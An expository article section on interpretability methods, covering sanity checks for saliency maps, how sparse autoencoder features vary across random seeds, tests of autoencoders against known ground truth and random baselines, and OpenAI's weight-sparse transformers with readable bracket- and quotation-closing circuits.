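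Researchers had already run a similar check on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a network's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues start from a network whose output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The importance of each input depends on its weight, so an explanation should change when the weights do. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random ones, all together or layer by layer, and compared the maps. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), they found that the maps from some methods, including guided backpropagation, didn't depend on the weights. Such a map can still look convincing, because if it mainly traces outlines, it will highlight a bird in a photograph, where a person would expect the network to find its evidence.

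The choice of pictures can affect whether saliency maps distinguish a trained network from a random one. If a picture contains only one object, maps from both networks may highlight it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a test in which each picture contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, but only one determined the right answer. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network. Average interpretability scores may have a similar weakness, because features that respond to a single token are easy to describe in any network and can hide differences among other features.

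### Two dictionaries for one network

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with different random seeds on one layer of a Pythia model with 160 million weights. Each autoencoder had 32,768 hidden units, and both received the same data in the same order.

They then paired the features so that the average similarity between partners was as high as possible. A pair counted as shared if the weights into the two units had a cosine of at least 0.7, the weights out of them did too, and both sets of weights gave the same pairing. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees, but it is far above chance in this layer, where two random directions among 768 dimensions almost always have a cosine between −0.15 and 0.15.

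Only 42 per cent of the features were shared between seeds. For an autoencoder with about 131,000 features trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent were shared. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders for the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of an autoencoder's features still appeared in none of the others. Some of these features were easy to interpret even though they depended on the seed. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865, compared with an average of 0.72.

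The overlap fell when the autoencoders were wider or had more active units, and rose with longer training. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found an overlap of more than 90 per cent, but with smaller autoencoders and a different activation function. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a useful way of dividing up a model's activity rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

Two sets of features that don't match can still describe the same structure in a model, so the features aren't arbitrary. Suppose a model's activity can point in any direction in a plane, as in the arithmetic networks that arrange numbers in a circle. Three features 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point, and so can the same three turned by 60 degrees. The nearest features in the two sets have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of them match, but both sets describe the same plane.

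In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Many features appeared in nearly every run, a smaller group appeared in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. The unstable features changed with the random seed, but together they covered much the same part of the activity space each time.

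Removing stable features also damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features more often responded to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments. The 75 per cent figure isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent, because Gerasimov and colleagues studied a different model, used half as many features, and compared only each unit's output weights.

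*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that autoencoders with three different seeds gave nearly identical overall results but differed in their individual features. A conclusion about a whole layer may therefore be more secure than one about a single named feature. A researcher who relies on a particular feature should report how often it appears with other seeds.

### Tests with a known answer

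Testing a method on an untrained network can show that it finds too much, but to test whether it finds the right thing, researchers need a system they already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied popular neuroscience methods to a classic microprocessor. Engineers already knew how it worked at every level, and the researchers could run any experiment they liked on it.

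Neuroscientists often damage a part of a brain and observe which abilities disappear. Suppose someone removes a transistor from a processor, and one video game stops working while another still runs. The transistor might belong to a circuit for some kind of arithmetic that only the first game needs, so the result doesn't show that anything in the circuit represents that game. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* argues that an investigator who used such damage, or recordings of the electrical activity of whole regions, would still be far from explaining how a processor works.

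Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial data whose components they knew. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point by adding about 20 of them together in different amounts. The autoencoders had 3,200 hidden units, with about 20 active at once, so their design matched the way the data was made.

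When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the 3,200 directions. BatchTopK, a variant that applies the limit to a whole batch of examples, recovered only 3 but still explained about 67 per cent of the variance. When some directions were much more common than others, as researchers expect in language models, all four autoencoders explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the directions, and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, mostly the most common ones. Reconstructing the data well is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

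The researchers then turned to Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and trained autoencoders with some of their parts fixed at random. In one version the directions in the decoder never changed. In another they could move, but only as long as they kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting positions. In a third, the weights into the hidden units stayed random. These are the results for BatchTopK:

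| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Detecting a concept from one feature | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder close to its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing test measures whether changing a few features can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the city's language. On automated interpretability, the version with a nearly fixed decoder scored 0.88 and the fully trained version scored 0.90.

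Korznikov and colleagues say that the random baselines match fully trained autoencoders, but no single baseline does so on every measure. In their significance tests, with three seeds for each design, full training gave better reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, better detection in 21 and better editing in 20. The nearly fixed decoder is also less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting position can have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction that training favours. When the researchers required a cosine of 0.95, which reduces this component to 0.31, the editing score was still 0.68. So the baselines do show that an autoencoder can score well on these measures even when its directions have hardly changed in training.

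Chanin (2026) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that two of six standard measures could fall as an autoencoder trained, which would make an untrained one look better. When Chanin compared four similar designs with three seeds each, the best-scoring design on several measures changed with each seed. The most reliable measure used 113 test datasets, up from five in an older version.

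Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position*, defend sparse autoencoders as a way to discover unknown concepts. They consider the method especially powerful for this, though they accept that it may be less effective for acting on concepts researchers already know. Dependence on the seed is less of a problem for discovery. A feature can suggest a hypothesis, and if the researcher then confirms it in some other way, it doesn't matter that another seed would have suggested something else. But the seed matters a great deal for claims that something is absent, because a run without a feature for deception may have missed it.

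### Building a network that is easier to read

Designers can build a network that is easier to read, instead of looking for a readable description of an ordinary one. Hinton added weight decay to the family-tree network partly to make it more interpretable, and the designers of concept bottleneck models chose in advance what some units would represent. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI imposed a different kind of organisation on transformers trained on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually tightened the limit until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

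They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could still do the task with everything else held at its average activity. They required a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. The sixteenfold difference in circuit size between sparse and ordinary models comes from this test. Disabling only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

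The circuit for closing quotations has only nine connections. One hidden unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value, which determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average reaches the threshold for a nested list. This method should fail on long lists. As a simplified example, suppose the threshold is 0.15.

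| List | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Closing brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, short | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one |
| Nested, short | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two |
| Nested, long | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one (wrong) |

When Gao and colleagues gave the sparse model longer nested lists, it made this mistake. They could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. They had predicted both errors from the circuit, so their explanation applied to cases they hadn't used to find it.

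The designers imposed the small size of these circuits, but they didn't specify how the model should count brackets. During training, the model learned to do this by averaging.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both, but the researchers haven't managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. In more complex tasks, a concept was often spread over several units that also did other things.

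A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tries to explain single weights instead of whole circuits. It reports success for a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models, but not in ordinary ones. The result supports the claim that the sparsity constraint makes a network easier to read. It also suggests that reading a network weight by weight doesn't simply transfer to ordinary models.

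Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of network more directly. They trained a sparse model and a set of "bridges" that translate activity between it and an existing ordinary model. They then gave the sparse model a string that began with a double quotation mark, changed its signal for the type of mark, and translated this change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

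These experiments show that the ordinary model contains something the translated signal can influence. However, the sparse model and the bridges were trained to match the ordinary model's behaviour, and each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder. The tests that exposed problems with autoencoders would therefore be useful here too. If bridges trained with different seeds led to different circuits for the same ordinary model, the circuit would depend partly on the method. Training bridges to a model with random weights would show how easily the method produces a readable circuit from a network that has learned nothing.

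Long nested lists also misled ordinary models of similar ability, which is some evidence that these models count brackets in a similar way. But an attention head that attends equally to every token must give each one less attention as the text gets longer, whether or not most of the network's weights are zero. The two kinds of model could therefore share the weakness because they share an architecture, even if their circuits differ. To show that an ordinary model uses the same circuit, researchers would have to find the averaged bracket signal inside it and show that changing the signal changes the model's answer.
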